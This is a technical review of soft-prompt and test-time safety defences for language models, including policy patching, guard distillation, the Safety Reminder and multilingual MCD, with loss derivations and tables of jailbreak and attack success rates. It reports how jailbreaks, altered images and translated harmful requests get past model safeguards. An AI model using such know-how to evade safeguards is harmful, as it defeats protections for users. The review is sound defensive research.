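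Zheng and colleagues suggest that answers are a sparse signal, and that 200 of them are too few to teach a model when to refuse. They also point out that the loss does not protect ordinary answers, so a trainer would have to mix in general material to stop the model from getting worse at other tasks. They did not test either explanation by adding data. Their comparison therefore shows that DRO makes better use of a small dataset, but not how well imitation works with more or better examples.

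### A safer model's answers

Policy patching, the method of Arif and colleagues, takes its training examples from a safer reference model. Training requires only that model's text, so the reference model can belong to a different family or be available only through a company's API. The patch's 50 vectors usually start as the embeddings of a short written safety instruction.

Training has two stages. The first is plain prompt tuning, where the desired answer y* is what the reference model writes when it always picks its most likely next token:

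L_SFT(P) = −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | [P; X], y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁)

The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request. The preferred answer, y_w, comes from the reference model, and the rejected one, y_l, comes from the original model without the patch. Writing p_P for the probability with the patch and p₀ for the probability without it, the loss for each pair is

L_DPO(P) = −log σ(β r)

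r = log [p_P(y_w) / p₀(y_w)] − log [p_P(y_l) / p₀(y_l)]

With no patch, r is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If a patch makes the preferred answer 100 times more likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, r rises to 9.2 and the loss falls to 0.335 at β = 0.1, the value in the main experiments. So the second stage trains the model to avoid the rejected answer as well as to write the preferred one.

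In tests on toxic text, each stage alone had a weakness. After the first stage, the patched model ranked the safer answer higher in only about half of the pairs, no better than chance. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

Many pairs of answers teach little, because the reference model's answer may be barely safer or may itself be harmful. Arif and colleagues therefore give each answer a risk score S and keep a pair only if it passes two filters:

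|S(y_l) − S(y_w)| > τ_margin and S(y_w) < τ_winner

For toxicity, the thresholds were 0.3 for the gap between the two scores and 0.5 for the "safe" answer's score. A pair scoring 0.9 and 0.55 has a wide enough gap but fails the second filter because the "safe" answer is still too toxic. For harmful requests, a pair was kept only if Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, labeled the reference model's answer safe and the original model's answer unsafe.

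Arif and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Without protection, the attack success rate was between 68% and 70%. A written instruction lowered it to 28% for Llama-3-8B, 40% for Gemma 2 9B and 57% for Mistral-7B, while the patch lowered it to 0% for all three. The patch also lowered the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak attack from 100% to 0%.

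There are good reasons to discount these zeros. The researchers had first made the models unusually compliant by fine-tuning them on harmless instructions, so there was a lot of lost safety to restore. They also used Llama Guard 3 both to select the training pairs and to grade the answers. Most importantly, they trained the patch for harmful requests only on refusals and did not test it on harmless requests, so a patch that made the model refuse everything would have scored just as well.

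That experiment checked quality only by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict. In all three cases, the patched and reference models had identical perplexity to four decimal places, which is odd because the sample answers in the paper differ in wording.

The toxicity patches had a better test of usefulness. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score barely changed for Llama-2-7B (45.7% to 45.1%) or Llama-3-8B (66.0% to 65.9%), but Aya-23-8B dropped from 49.4% to 44.0%. Aya-23's toxicity also fell the most, so the patch may have changed that model too much.

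Arif and colleagues compared the patch with LoRA only on toxicity, using Llama-2-7B, the same data and the same two stages for both. They scored each method by the average toxicity of its worst answer to each prompt.

| | Final toxicity | Training time | Slowdown in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.24 | 1.70 hours | 2.5% |
| LoRA, smallest setting | 0.24 | 2.00 hours | 22.5% |
| LoRA, usual setting | 0.21 | 2.32 hours | 24.0% |

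LoRA at its usual setting did somewhat better than the patch, and it stayed ahead with less training data. LoRA's slowdown is a weaker argument for the patch than it seems, because it disappears once an engineer merges the LoRA correction into the weights. The patch still has the advantages of being smaller and easy to remove.

Training a patch for a new goal also tends to weaken its earlier training. With a patch trained against toxicity, 43% of test prompts produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts. Further training of the same patch against gender bias raised this to 58%, whether or not the researchers mixed in old toxicity examples. A third round of training, on harmful requests, raised it to 85%. Averaging the numbers in three separately trained patches produced a patch with a rate of 99%. These results are a reason to avoid adding goals one after another, but Arif and colleagues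 did not report a patch trained on all three from the start.

### A model with a guard

Many companies add a second model, called a guard model, that reads each answer and replaces it with a fixed refusal if it looks unsafe. This works well but is demanding for a phone. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) found that a guard raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's share of safe answers from 71% to 99%, but doubled the memory needed and more than doubled the computation per token. They therefore trained a soft prompt to make the model alone behave like the model and guard together.

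Let p(r) be the probability that the guarded system gives response r to a request, and q(r) the same probability for the model with the soft prompt. Training tries to bring q close to p, and Alfarra and colleagues tested two measures of the distance between them, total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_TV = ½ Σᵣ |p(r) − q(r)|

D_KL = Σᵣ p(r) log [p(r) / q(r)]

Suppose the guarded system refuses a request 90% of the time, the model with the soft prompt refuses it 70% of the time, and both give the same answer whenever they don't refuse. Then D_TV is 0.2 and D_KL is about 0.116.

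If someone scores responses on any scale from −1 to 1, the average scores of the two systems can differ by at most 2D_TV, which is itself at most √(2D_KL). In the example, these limits are 0.40 and 0.48. They are useful only where the distance is known to be small. Training reduces the distance on the training requests, but an attacker will choose different ones. A soft prompt that copied the guarded system perfectly would also copy the guard's mistakes.

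Total variation is hard to optimize directly, so the researchers replaced it with an objective based on logarithms. The model without a soft prompt first writes an answer y, and the guard gives a probability s that y is safe. Training then maximizes

s · min(0, log [q(y) / s]) + (1 − s) · min(0, log [q(y_r) / (1 − s)])

where y_r is the fixed refusal. If the guard is confident that the answer is safe, the first term dominates and the soft prompt learns to leave the answer alone. If the guard is confident that it is unsafe, the second term dominates and the soft prompt learns to produce the refusal. The min stops rewarding the refusal once its probability reaches 1 − s, which should limit overreaction.

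A long answer as a whole has a tiny probability under any model, so the min rarely affects the first term. The objective as written is therefore close to plain prompt tuning with two targets, weighted by the guard's verdict. The data differs more from Zheng and colleagues' baseline than the objective does, because it has 10,000 requests instead of 200 and nobody has to label them.

Alfarra and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors for each of four models that had 1 to 3 billion parameters and were compressed to run on small devices. A small version of Llama Guard 3 supplied the training signal and a larger version graded the results. On HarmBench, the soft prompt improved safety by about 20% for Gemma 2 2B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and added less than 10% to the computation. On a set of known jailbreak prompts, the reported gain was a little over 5%.

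Soft prompts beat LoRA at all seven learning rates (the size of each training step) that Alfarra and colleagues tried, sometimes by more than 20%. Arif and colleagues found that LoRA did better at its usual setting and tied at its smallest. The results probably differ because Alfarra and colleagues gave LoRA only as many trainable numbers as the soft prompt, far fewer than engineers normally use. Soft prompts therefore look better with very few trainable numbers, but this is not evidence that they beat LoRA in general. Steering vectors, which are added to the model's hidden states as it runs, did worse than both. They helped the 1-billion-parameter model slightly but made the 3-billion-parameter one less safe.

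The researchers also tried optimizing the guard's score directly instead of using imitation. They used REINFORCE, which samples answers from the model and makes those that the guard rates as safe more likely. It hardly improved safety on HarmBench. Another baseline trained the soft prompt to predict the text in the dataset, which gave small gains at best and reduced safety at higher learning rates. The usefulness scores below come from tests on a phone. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

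| What the soft prompt trained on | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No soft prompt | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Text in the dataset | 42.7% | 19.3% |
| Guard's score (REINFORCE) | 70.7% | 54.9% |
| Guarded system, KL | 67.7% | 45.1% |
| Guarded system, total variation | 65.4% | 48.5% |

Copying the guarded system preserved far more of the model's ability than copying the dataset, probably because the model itself had written most of the guarded system's answers. Mathematics scores still fell by 4 to 7 points, which is large enough for users to notice, though Alfarra and colleagues call the remaining loss minimal. Neither benchmark contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so we can't learn much about false refusals from the scores.

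### Interrupting an answer midway

All the prompts so far come before the request and have to prevent a harmful answer from starting. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) instead inserts trained vectors into the answer while the model is writing it. The paper studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. An attacker can hide a request in an image, or alter an image slightly to make the model more likely to comply.

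The idea for *SafetyReminder* came from a pattern that Tang, Xin and colleagues call delayed safety awareness. A jailbroken model may write out instructions for hacking a computer and then add that hacking is illegal and unethical. In the final version of the paper, they found such safety language mostly at the beginning and end of answers. When an attacker supplied the first words of a harmful answer, more of this language came at the end. They conclude that the model can recognize the harm but fails to act on it in the middle of an answer. But the model could also be copying a style when it adds a closing warning, since much of its training text ends dangerous instructions with a disclaimer.

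To train the vectors, they take a harmful request, add the opening part of a harmful answer, insert the soft prompt and use a refusal as the target. For harmless requests, they cut a good answer at a random point and train the model to continue as if nothing had been inserted. The loss is

L = L_harmful + L_benign + 0.05 L_cls

The first two terms are the usual prompt-tuning losses on the refusal and on the rest of the good answer. The third applies a fixed classifier to the top layer's hidden state, much like DRO's harmfulness regression. This term is low when the classifier separates harmful cases from harmless ones.

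The soft prompt has only four vectors. After every 16 tokens, the program inserts them and runs the classifier. If the classifier's harm score is above 0.8, the vectors stay and steer the model toward a refusal. Otherwise the program removes them and the answer continues. In the 2025 version, these checks slowed the models by about 10%.

That version also included a direct comparison with plain prompt tuning on the same data. The table gives average attack success rates.

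| Model | Attack | No defence | Plain prompt tuning | Safety Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful requests | 76.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Altered images | 94.2% | 61.8% | 3.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | Harmful requests | 18.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | Altered images | 91.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Harmful requests | 19.9% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Altered images | 95.4% | 53.0% | 7.9% |

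The Safety Reminder and plain prompt tuning handled ordinary harmful requests about equally well, but the Safety Reminder did much better on altered images, which neither had seen in training. The classifier term in its loss does not explain the advantage, because without that term, attacks using the most heavily altered images still succeeded only 7.3% of the time on LLaVA, compared with 69.6% for plain prompt tuning. The advantage more likely comes from acting after the harmful answer has begun, when the attacker's aim is visible in the text.

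Plain prompt tuning also lowered Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, from 59.0 to 31.3. With the Safety Reminder, the score was 55.8. Tang and colleagues suspect the drop came from overfitting to a small dataset, which is consistent with the loss of usefulness that Zheng and colleagues saw with their 200 questions. LLaVA, a weaker model, improved slightly with plain prompt tuning.

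The final version added text attacks and compared the Safety Reminder with DRO. Across six tests, DRO reduced LLaVA's average attack success rate from 76.1% to 62.0%, while the Safety Reminder reduced it to 5.0%. On Qwen2-VL, the rate was 50.0% without a defence, 43.0% with DRO and 4.7% with the Safety Reminder. DRO hardly helped against altered images, but it was designed for text. The Safety Reminder left MM-Vet scores almost unchanged and raised refusals on that test only slightly, from 2.3% to 3.7% on LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% on Qwen2-VL.

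When Tang and colleagues trained with the classifier term alone, the average attack success rate on four tests was 74.7%, compared with 78.4% for no defence and 6.2% for the full loss. DRO's ablation also showed that making harm easier to read from the hidden state does little unless the model is also trained to refuse. The result also weakens one piece of evidence for reawakened "awareness". Plots show harmful and harmless cases separating again with the soft prompt in place, but the researchers had trained the prompt to produce that separation.

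### Adjusting each request separately

A trained prompt has to work for requests that were not in its training data. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) avoid this problem by adjusting each request separately. They change the embeddings of the user's own words, without adding any vectors, until the answer becomes harmless.

Their signal is OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. Let Φ(X) be the highest of these scores for the model's answer to a request with embeddings X. The service reveals no gradient, so the method estimates one by trial. It adds small random changes Uᵢ to the embeddings, generates an answer each time and computes

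g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

where μ sets the size of the changes and N is their number, with 8 being enough in practice. Changes that raise the harm score count toward g and changes that lower it count against it, so a step in the direction of −g should make the answer safer. The method repeats this up to ten times and stops once the score is below 0.1. As with DRO, the adjusted embeddings still map back to the original words.

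On 2,000 disguised harmful requests, the number of answers that the service flagged fell from 218 to 0 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 165 to 0 for Qwen3-14B, and from 278 to 59 for the small Gemma 3 1B. Each request that needed adjusting took 12 to 28 seconds on average, depending on the model, and the result can't be reused for the next request. A soft prompt takes hours to train but then adds almost no delay.

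The zeros are partly a result of how the test is designed, because the method keeps trying until the moderation service approves the answer, and Saglam and Kalogerias then count how many answers the same service flags. A separate judge model would make the test fairer. Saglam and Kalogerias also found that harm scores did not rise on 210 harmless requests with suspicious framing, but refusals score low too, so this check cannot rule out false refusals.

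### What the studies tested

| Method | Training signal | Data | Length | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | Example answers | 200 questions with answers | Same as the written prompt | Harmful requests, fixed suffixes, usefulness |
| Policy patching | Safer model's answers, then preferences | 1,079 examples for toxicity | 50 vectors | Toxicity, gender bias, harmful requests, jailbreaks |
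| Guard distillation | Output of a model with a guard | 10,000 unlabelled requests | 100 vectors | Harmful requests, jailbreak prompts, usefulness |
| Safety Reminder | Refusals after a harmful start, plus a classifier | 512 examples, and 512 more for the classifier | 4 vectors, inside the answer | Harmful requests, altered images, suffixes, usefulness |
| Test-Time Safety Alignment | Moderation score for each answer | None in advance | No added vectors | Harmful requests, disguised requests |

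All of these tests were in English. Arif and colleagues came closest to testing other languages, since they patched Aya-23, a multilingual model, and took their detoxified reference models from a 2024 study by Xiaochen Li, Yong and Bach of whether detoxification training carries over between languages.

Imitating refusals in more languages does not always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three small open models to refuse like OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages. On MultiJail, all three became easier to jailbreak, by up to 16.6 percentage points, even though the teacher's answers were safe. The training used LoRA, so a soft prompt might behave differently.

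## How is one safety prompt trained on several languages?

Li and colleagues built MCD by extending DRO. They translated the training questions into four more languages and added a loss that brings the hidden states for different translations of a question closer together. Unlike the distillation study, MCD doesn't change the model's weights or copy written answers. It still uses the same soft prompt for every request, so the operator doesn't need to detect the language first.

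### The training questions

Li and colleagues translated DRO's 100 harmful and 100 harmless English questions into Danish, Korean, Greek and Irish. They wanted languages from different families with different ways of forming words, but all of these except Korean are Indo-European, like English.

Each translated question keeps the label of its English original, so nobody has to label harmful requests in Irish. As with DRO, nobody has to write example answers either. This helps with low-resource languages, where good safety data is scarce.

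Translation may weaken one of DRO's controls, however. Zheng and colleagues built each pair of harmful and harmless questions around one verb. One example they gave GPT-3.5 was "frame", as in framing a photograph or framing someone for a crime. Many languages need two different verbs here, so the translated questions differ in wording as well as in harmfulness.

### The algorithm

Training goes as follows:

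1. Copy the embeddings of the official Llama 2 safety prompt, which is in English, into the trainable matrix P.
2. Find the low-dimensional space and fit the refusal direction, as in DRO.
3. Choose one language as the centre. The other four are auxiliary languages for now.
4. Draw a small batch of questions in the centre language and another in the auxiliary languages.
5. Put P before each question, run the frozen model and record the hidden states.
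6. Compute DRO's refusal loss L_r and harmfulness loss L_h.
7. Average the hidden states of the auxiliary languages.
8. Compute the new multilingual loss L_m, which is the distance between that average and the centre language's hidden state, and DRO's regularization loss L_U.
9. Add up the four losses and change P slightly to lower the total.
10. Repeat steps 4 to 9 a fixed number of times, then make the next language the centre and continue with the same P.

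Li and colleagues call this a rotation, but in their algorithm each of the five languages is the centre only once, and then training ends. MCD therefore trains on the languages partly in sequence, which carries a risk of forgetting, as with the patch that Arif and colleagues trained for one goal after another. MCD's stages have much more in common, because they all aim at the same kind of refusal and the earlier languages stay involved through L_m. Still, the last stage favors whichever language comes last. Li and colleagues do not state the training order, but they always list Irish last. If Irish was also last in training, its position could partly explain a good result in Irish. Repeating the training with the languages in a different order would show how much.

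Rotation also increases the computation needed for training. DRO took 160 steps with 50 questions in each. If every centre language gets 160 steps, MCD takes 800, and if every language contributes 50 questions to each step, the model processes 250 questions at a time. Under both assumptions, MCD needs about 25 times DRO's computation. The extra computation is needed only once, during training, and the finished prompt is as quick to use as DRO's.

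### The multilingual loss

Let xᵢ be the hidden state for a question in language i, with P in front, and let N be the number of languages. The multilingual loss is

L_m = Σᵢ d(xᵢ, x̄₋ᵢ)

x̄₋ᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ

Here x̄₋ᵢ is the average hidden state of all the languages except i, and d is a measure of distance. The formula adds up the distances with every language as the centre, whereas the algorithm appears to use one centre at a time. The full objective is

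L = L_r + L_h + 0.001 L_m + 0.001 L_U

An invented example with three languages and two-dimensional hidden states shows what L_m does. The first number in each hidden state is the refusal score, and the second represents everything else. The question is harmful, and d is the squared distance.

| Centre language | Its hidden state | Average of the other two | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 0) | (1, 3) | 18 |
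| Danish | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Irish | (0, 4) | (3, 1) | 18 |

The refusal scores correspond to a 98% chance of refusal in English, 88% in Danish and 50% in Irish. L_m is 18 + 0 + 18 = 36. With Danish as the centre, the distance is zero because the average of English and Irish falls exactly on Danish, even though the two are far apart. Training with Danish as the only centre would therefore miss the gap between English and Irish, which is a good reason to give every language a turn as the centre or to compute the whole sum at each step.

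Suppose training could move one language's hidden state at a time. It could improve the Irish one by moving it to (2, 2), or worsen the English one by moving it to the same point. For each case, the table gives L_m and the average L_r over the three languages, but leaves out L_h and L_U.

| | L_m | Average L_r | L_r + 0.001 L_m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36 | 0.693 | 0.729 |
| Irish moves to (2, 2) | 12 | 0.504 | 0.516 |
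| English moves to (2, 2) | 12 | 1.171 | 1.183 |

L_m falls from 36 to 12 in both cases because it depends only on how closely the languages agree, whether on refusing or on complying. The two cases differ in L_r, which falls when the Irish refusal score rises and increases sharply when the English score drops. So L_m can help spread protection from English to Irish only if L_r is strong enough to make the languages agree on refusing.

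All the languages share the same P, so training cannot move them separately, and any change to P that affects Irish is likely to affect English too. Among the changes to P that improve refusal, L_m favors those that also bring the languages together.

### Which language moves most

With the squared distance, a little algebra shows what the sum over all centres measures. If x̄ is the average over all N languages, then xᵢ − x̄₋ᵢ = (N/(N − 1)) (xᵢ − x̄), so

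L_m = (N/(N − 1))² Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

L_m is then the spread of the hidden states around their common average, multiplied by a constant. In the example, the spread is 8 + 0 + 8 = 16 and the constant is (3/2)² = 2.25, so L_m is again 36.

L_m therefore pulls hardest on the language furthest from the average. Suppose four languages have a refusal score of 4 and Irish has a score of 0. The average is 3.2, so Irish is 3.2 away from it and the others are 0.8 away. The pull on Irish is toward refusal and is four times as strong as on any other language. But if English has a score of 4 and the other four languages have a score of 0, L_m mainly pulls English toward compliance.

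OpenChat-3.5 started training closer to the second case. With the written safety prompt, it was safer on AdvBench in English than in the other four languages. Attack success rates only roughly indicate where the hidden states lie, but they suggest that L_m alone would have protected this model poorly.

Li and colleagues say they give L_m a weight of 0.001 to bring the safety of other languages up to the level of English, but the formula for L_m doesn't treat English as the target. Several other methods do use a dominant or high-resource language as the target. *MPO* (2025) trains other languages to match the dominant language's reward gap, which is roughly how strongly the model favors a safe answer over an unsafe one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) computes a change to the model's weights that maps harmful requests in low-resource languages onto the safe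 internal states that high-resource languages produce. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English, while the student gets only the low-resource version and learns from the teacher.

These one-way designs are less likely to make English worse, but they assume that the dominant language is the safest. That assumption failed for Llama-3.3-70B in Neuwinger and colleagues' tests. A symmetric loss with a strong L_r can use whichever language is safest, which is an argument for Li and colleagues' choice.

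*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to L_m. It adds a consistency loss to existing single-language safety training. This loss pushes the vectors for different translations of a prompt to point in the same direction. Like L_m, it needs translated prompts but no answers in low-resource languages.

### How much agreement is desirable

Because L_m acts on the whole hidden state, reducing it to zero would make all five hidden states identical. The model would then assign the same probabilities to the first token whichever language the user wrote in, even though a Korean answer should start differently from a Danish one. The best value of L_m is therefore above zero.

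L_U may prevent this problem, because it limits changes only outside the four components in which the regressions measure refusal. Together, the two losses could make the languages more alike on refusal while preserving most of what distinguishes Korean from Danish. This depends on how strong L_m is relative to L_U. Li and colleagues conclude that their training produces a unified multilingual representation, but they base this on attack success rates and do not report how far apart the hidden states were before and after training.

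### Two simpler designs

Part of any improvement over DRO could come simply from having questions in more languages. Li and colleagues therefore also trained two simpler kinds of prompt with DRO's own losses and settings. For the mixture, they divided the original 200 questions among the five languages, which gives each language 20 harmful and 20 harmless ones. For the parallel design, they used all 200 questions in all five languages, or 1,000 in total. (They give the total as 500, apparently counting only one of the two kinds.)

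| Design | Training questions | Losses | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | 200 in English | L_r, L_h, L_U | |
| Mixture | 40 in each of five languages | L_r, L_h, L_U | More languages, same total |
| Parallel | 200 in each of five languages | L_r, L_h, L_U | Five times the data, with every question in every language |
| MCD | 200 in each of five languages | L_r, L_h, L_U, L_m | The multilingual loss and the rotation |

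Comparing DRO with the mixture is the cleanest test because both use the same amount of data and computation, so any difference should come from the variety of languages. The equal computation also makes the mixture attractive in practice. However, each language gets few questions, and a topic that appears only in Korean might be easier or harder to learn than one that appears only in Greek.

The parallel design trains the prompt on five times as many questions per language as the mixture does, and it includes each question in several languages. It may also involve more training, because at DRO's settings 1,000 questions take 800 steps instead of 160. If the parallel prompt does better than the mixture, any of these differences could be responsible. If it does worse, the extra steps may have caused overfitting.

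MCD adds both L_m and the rotation to the parallel design. Testing L_m separately would mean keeping the rotation and dropping only the loss. Li and colleagues list an ablation "without L_m", but its scores are identical to the parallel design's for every language and benchmark they report, so it is almost certainly the same trained prompt under another name. The paper therefore has no evidence on whether the rotation helps, or whether L_m would work just as well if every batch mixed all five languages.

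### Gaps in the description

Anyone who wants to rebuild MCD from the paper has to make several choices, and some of them could change the results. The most important concerns the distance d, which Li and colleagues never define. Take two hidden states of width 4,096 that differ by 1 in every position:

| Distance | Value | After multiplying by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 4,096 | 4.096 |
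| Euclidean | 64 | 0.064 |
| Mean squared difference | 1 | 0.001 |

At the start of training, L_r is 0.693 for every question. In this example, the squared Euclidean distance would make L_m about six times as large as L_r, so agreement between languages could outweigh refusal. With the mean squared difference, L_m would have almost no effect. Cosine distance, another common choice, compares only the directions of the two vectors and never exceeds 2, so it would add at most 0.002. We can't tell how strongly L_m influences training at a weight of 0.001 without knowing d.

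The paper also doesn't state which language's questions Li and colleagues used to fit the refusal direction. Presumably they used English, as in DRO. An English direction might work reasonably well in other languages. *Minionese* (2026) describes earlier work with translated requests in 14 languages. That work found that refusal directions carry over between languages, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English.

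Fitting the direction on all five languages would raise two problems. First, Zheng and colleagues detected refusals of harmless questions by searching the answers for English phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss a refusal in Danish or Greek. Second, the four principal components that DRO keeps could all end up distinguishing the languages, leaving little information about refusal. This could happen if hidden states differ more between languages than between refusing and complying, because the average hidden states of five languages generally span four dimensions. Subtracting each language's average beforehand would avoid this, but Li and colleagues don't mention doing so.

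A caption describes the low-dimensional space as the first m dimensions of the hidden state, but in DRO it consists of the first m principal components, which combine all of the dimensions. The caption is probably loosely worded, since the formula for L_U matches DRO's.

It is also unclear which questions L_r and L_h apply to. The order of the steps suggests that they use only the batch in the centre language. In that case, no refusal loss would apply to English during the Irish stage, so L_m could pull English toward compliance. If L_r covers all five languages at every step, this risk is much smaller, but then the centre language differs from the others only in L_m.

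L_m makes sense only if the two batches in step 4 contain translations of the same questions. The algorithm draws the batches separately and does not require them to match, although the surrounding text describes translating the same query into different languages. With unmatched batches, L_m could push a harmful Danish question toward the average of harmless ones.

Equation 1 of the paper seems to describe a different procedure from the algorithm. The equation is F(x; L \ {langᵢ}) → ŷ_aux, where F is the model, x is a question in the centre language, L \ {langᵢ} is the set of auxiliary languages and ŷ_aux is an "auxiliary prediction". In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, Li and colleagues explain that the model uses the auxiliary languages as additional context. Taken literally, this would mean putting the translations into the input along with the question and comparing the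 model's predictions. The algorithm instead runs the languages through the model, averages hidden states and compares them, without producing any predictions. The September version rewords the explanation but does not change the algorithm, so Equation 1 is best understood as an informal description of what L_m is for.

In the later version, the appendix on significance tests describes the methods in ways that do not fit the main text, where training changes only the prompt. It expands MCD as "Multilingual Contrastive Decoding" and describes DRO as a decoding method, meaning one that changes how the model picks its next token. It also calls the parallel design a variant without cross-lingual mixture, and the mixture a variant that uses a simple average distribution. The detailed account of the two simpler designs elsewhere in the appendix is consistent with the main text, so it is the better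 guide.

The equations aren't enough to work out the distance function, the training order or the data behind the refusal direction. The natural place to look for these details is the code repository that Li and colleagues link to in their abstract.

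## How well does it protect the languages it was trained on?

Li and colleagues tested MCD in its five training languages, using the 100 MaliciousInstruct requests and the first 100 AdvBench requests in each. On both benchmarks, all three main models gave fewer harmful answers on average with MCD than with any alternative. The size of the safety improvement is less certain because the judge model makes different errors in different languages. There is also little evidence about the protection's downsides for ordinary users.

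### Scores in the five languages

The table gives the average attack success rate over the five languages, first on MaliciousInstruct and then on AdvBench. Mistral-7B is Mistral-Instruct v0.1, the model that improved most with DRO.

| Defence | OpenChat-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% / 68.2% | 67.8% / 80.8% | 17.4% / 17.4% |
| Text safety prompt | 28.2% / 28.4% | 38.8% / 59.4% | 23.0% / 18.2% |
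| Perplexity filter | 57.2% / 69.0% | 69.4% / 82.8% | 17.4% / 17.4% |
| DRO | 24.6% / 28.0% | 13.6% / 26.6% | 22.8% / 24.6% |
| Mixture | 12.0% / 17.2% | 11.4% / 25.8% | 13.4% / 20.4% |
| Parallel | 15.6% / 19.0% | 8.0% / 25.8% | 7.6% / 10.0% |
| MCD | 4.0% / 11.4% | 5.2% / 11.8% | 2.0% / 6.0% |

The 4.0% average given here for MCD on OpenChat and MaliciousInstruct differs from the 7.6% printed in the paper. The five scores in that row are 3, 2, 3, 8 and 4, which average 4.0%, and the paper's ablation table also gives 4.0% for the same prompt. The printed variance doesn't match the row either, so both printed numbers may be left over from an earlier run. MCD has the lowest average with either figure.

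On Qwen, MCD cut the MaliciousInstruct rate from 17.4% with no prompt to 2.0%. The drop is larger when measured from the text prompt's 23.0%, because the text prompt made this model less safe, especially in English, where the rate rose from 8% to 22%.

The perplexity filter blocks requests to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch garbled adversarial suffixes, but a translated request is an ordinary sentence. On Qwen, all ten scores are the same with the filter as without a defence, so it seems to have blocked nothing. On the other two models, some rates of harmful answers rose, by as much as 7 points for Mistral in Korean. Blocking requests can't cause more harmful answers, so these increases are presumably chance variation between runs. They suggest that a rate in the middle of the range can easily move by several points. Low rates vary less. If the true rate is 4%,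 a test with 100 requests will usually find between 1 and 8 harmful answers.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. These are the AdvBench rates with the text prompt and then with MCD:

| Model | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 6% → 2% | 16% → 4% | 20% → 3% | 46% → 33% | 54% → 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 69% → 10% | 66% → 14% | 70% → 7% | 65% → 21% | 27% → 7% |
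| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2% → 2% | 12% → 6% | 3% → 2% | 18% → 6% | 56% → 14% |

Protection in Irish improved a great deal on all three models, but OpenChat still answered a third of the Greek requests. DRO, which trains only on English, did worse in Greek than the text prompt on two of the models. It raised the share of Greek requests answered from 46% to 60% on OpenChat and from 18% to 45% on Qwen.

MCD had a lower rate than DRO in 28 of 30 direct comparisons across three models, two benchmarks and five languages, and this consistency is better evidence than any single score. In the other two comparisons, MCD tied once and was one point worse once.

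Some of MCD's gain over DRO comes just from training on more languages. The mixture used the same number of questions as DRO and did better on all three models and both benchmarks, although the difference on Mistral was small. For OpenChat on MaliciousInstruct, it accounts for about 60% of the improvement from DRO to MCD.

MCD's lead over the simpler designs on AdvBench often depends on Irish. Without Irish, OpenChat's average is 9.0% with the mixture and 10.5% with MCD, while Qwen's is 4.8% with the parallel design and 4.0% with MCD. Irish may have been the last language in training, which could have improved the Irish results. Nobody checked the judge model in Irish.

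Li and colleagues also cite low variance between languages as a sign of consistent protection. In the text they compare an AdvBench variance of 27.76 for MCD with 546.8 for DRO, but the MCD figure is from Mistral and the DRO figure is from OpenChat, where MCD's variance was 138.64. Variance is also a poor measure of safety. The perplexity filter had a variance of only 43.6 on OpenChat because it failed about equally in every language.

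### Llama-3 and other sizes of Qwen

Li and colleagues also tested a model with stronger safety training, Llama-3-8B, and a smaller Qwen model.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% / 17.8% | 31.8% / 27.2% |
| Text safety prompt | 2.2% / 4.0% | 44.4% / 27.6% |
| DRO | 4.4% / 5.4% | 28.6% / 14.8% |
| Mixture | 1.8% / 0.4% | not reported |
| Parallel | 4.2% / 7.2% | not reported |
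| MCD | 0.6% / 1.2% | 9.8% / 10.6% |

On Llama-3, the text prompt had already removed most of the harmful answers. The mixture beat MCD on AdvBench, but only by 2 harmful answers to 6 out of 500 requests. Across both benchmarks, the model gave 11 harmful answers to 1,000 requests with the mixture and 9 with MCD, so the two are practically tied. The mixture may be the better choice for a model like this because it takes much less compute to train.

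DRO and the parallel design did slightly worse on Llama-3 than the text prompt they started from. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues warned that MCD might be hard to apply to models with strong safeguards and could even do harm. The later version omits this warning. MCD did no harm on Llama-3, but the warning seems reasonable given the results for DRO and the parallel design.

With MCD, Qwen-2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 26% of the English MaliciousInstruct requests, but to only 2% of the Danish and 3% of the Irish ones. On AdvBench, its English rate was 7% with MCD, 4% with the text prompt and 0% with DRO. The multilingual loss, L_m, may have made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests in English, although the AdvBench difference is small enough to be chance.

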